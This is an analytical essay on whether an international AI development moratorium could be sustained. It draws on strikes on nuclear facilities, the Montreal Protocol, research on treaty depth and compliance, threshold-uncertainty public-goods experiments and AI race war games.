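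Fuhrmann and Kreps's forecast in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) is a useful test of how well such data can predict. They thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had no history of direct war. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had many facilities, perhaps including some undiscovered ones, whereas the earlier Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria had each needed to destroy only one main facility.

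The first reason no longer applied by June 2025, because Israel and Iran had exchanged missile fire in 2024. The attack therefore fits their statistical finding better than their forecast. Their second reason looks partly right. The bombs badly damaged the known plants, but it is still unclear what happened to the uranium. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

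Today's largest AI data centres, like the single reactors in Iraq and Syria, are easy to find and hard to replace quickly. But the record provides little evidence about attacks between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and the targets in the data did not. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, after China had the bomb, and decided against it.

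### A treaty backed by trade

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the success that supporters of an AI treaty most often cite. Governments signed it in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. They have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

Members had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) explains why this mattered. Without the restrictions, a country could benefit from a repaired ozone layer while others paid for it. With them, a country would want to join if losing trade cost it more than it saved by staying out, as long as it expected the others to join too. This turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. From 1991, rich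 members also gave poorer ones money to help them comply.

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising since about 2012. A year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers and the emissions fell, without any country having to leave the treaty or threaten China with ruin. But stopping the breach was also in the Chinese government's interest, since the gains had gone to small manufacturers. Outsiders also took about six years to notice the breach.

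The trade measures have an obvious equivalent in AI, since the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell to any country outside a moratorium. In other ways, the ozone case is less encouraging. Manufacturers could replace CFCs at moderate cost, and no country saw making them as a route to world dominance. AI has no substitute that would give a government the same growth or military power. Anyone could also detect CFC emissions by sampling the atmosphere, while hidden computing leaves no comparable trace.

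### The trouble with good compliance records

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments comply with treaties so often because they mostly sign undemanding ones. They doubt that even the Montreal Protocol changed much, since most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it, and they cite research suggesting that it mainly wrote down reductions polluters were already willing to make. They were writing when the treaty was young, and later amendments replaced its original target of halving CFC production with a complete phase-out, so this example has held up less well than their wider argument.

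Statisticians call this a selection problem. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, finds no more in the district that cut rehearsals by 75%, and concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Governments similarly tend to choose treaties that are easy for them to keep.

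Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In a simple model, two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods agree to lower their tariffs. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a 5% cut, each country needs to threaten only two periods of punishment. The largest cut they can sustain is about 37%, and that requires threatening to punish cheating forever.

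The arms control record fits this fairly well. The first SALT agreement froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about the numbers both sides already had or were building, and SALT II would have let their total nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. The naval limits between the world wars were more demanding, and cheating on them was systematic.

Downs and colleagues accept that the INF Treaty and START, which cut strategic warheads by about 40%, seem to have required deep cuts and had little formal enforcement. But they are unsure how much of the reduction was due to the treaties, because the Soviet Union was changing so fast that it might have cut its forces anyway. Trade is a clearer example for them. When governments agreed to much larger reductions in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it nearly automatic for a country to win the right to retaliate against a violator.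 Only one country had won that right in the previous half-century.

An AI moratorium would require about as large a change in behavior as a treaty can, at least from the United States and China, so by this argument it would need unusually strong penalties.

Countries with no interest in nuclear weapons are more likely to join the NPT. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, 2016) adjusts for this and still finds that members are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. That suggests the treaty holds some states back. But most of those states gave up a weapon they had not started to build, and did so under the protection or pressure of a great power.

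The results are poorer for treaties of all kinds taken together. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Only trade and finance treaties consistently worked. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that showed potential to make other treaties more effective, which supports Downs and colleagues. The review also gives their opponents some support, because it found that successful treaties tend to work more through norms and socialisation than through long legal processes.

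### Catastrophe in the laboratory

Past treaties differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate why one lasted and another failed. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition and keep the rest the same. Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game about avoiding a shared disaster. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of the game's four versions.

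Each student had €20 that could not be spent and €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The chips stood for efforts to prevent the disaster. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before choosing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

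In the simplest version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per student. A student who expected the others to buy 15 each would save €6 by buying none but would lose €15 through the disaster and €0.75 in payments for chips. The game is therefore a kind of stag hunt. Eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster. In each of the other two, a single student caused the failure by breaking a pledge.

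In the second version the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20. All ten groups succeeded. In the third and fourth versions the students didn't know the threshold, which could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and in the fourth they didn't know the size of the loss either. None of those 20 groups avoided the disaster. For 16 of them it was certain before anyone drew the threshold, and the other four had at best a one-in-five chance of avoiding it.

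The students who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others, about 16 chips each on average, but gave only about half that. Because the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student, plus the €0.05 payment. A €1 chip is therefore worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the student who buys it. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, which explains why the students gave so little.

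Each chip lowers the risk more when the threshold's range is narrower. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, one chip lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. If it lies between 140 and 160, a chip is worth only €0.80. A chip is worth more than it costs only when the range is narrower than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 100 students in each of five versions of the experiment.

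| Where the threshold could be | Groups sure of avoiding disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows probably come from the same groups as the 2012 results, because they match so closely. The new evidence is therefore in the three rows between them. Cooperation collapsed about where the theory predicted.

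AI is much more like the bottom row than the top one. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developers lose control of it, and proposed limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand. A treaty can set an exact legal limit, but a government that goes slightly over it will not expect catastrophe to follow at once. The experiments suggest that even sincere fear of a disaster at some unknown point would not keep states within the limit. Disagreement about how bad the disaster would be may matter less, as long as everyone thinks it would be bad enough.

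Cooperation also depends on how likely people think the disaster is. In an earlier game by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), groups that missed a known target faced a disaster with a fixed probability. Half the groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, and none did when it was 10%, the probability many AI researchers give for a disaster from AI.

Better science might narrow the uncertainty after a pause has begun. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of such a change with 240 people in 40 groups of six. The players had $40 each and contributed over ten rounds, so they could see whether others were keeping their promises. If a group's contributions fell short of a threshold, everyone in it lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold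 was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% |

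The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The success rate rose from 30% to 70%, but with only ten groups in each version, the rise was not statistically significant. Just two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. A vague warning made hardly any difference. A frightening incident might therefore help an AI moratorium less than a reliable test of when a system becomes dangerous, which nobody has yet.

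The results offer some encouragement to people who think a moratorium could hold. Players who did not know the threshold contributed $101 in total, when purely selfish players should in theory have contributed about $11. The games also had no inspectors or penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is uncertain, a treaty needs its own enforcement, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Their experiments are therefore evidence against relying on fear alone, but they do not show whether a well-enforced moratorium would last.

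### War games about AI

Experiments in which students buy poker chips leave out military rivalry and secrecy, but war games about AI include both. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several years of rapid progress. The facilitators found that races between the teams were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

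These games are better at revealing moves that planners have overlooked than at measuring how likely a moratorium is to hold. The organisers decide how fast AI advances and how dangerous it is, so they largely decide whether the players face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The players also know that nobody will die if they gamble and lose. Organisers would learn more by having teams play the same game many times and varying one term of the treaty, such as the chance that inspectors find a breakout or the size of the penalty.
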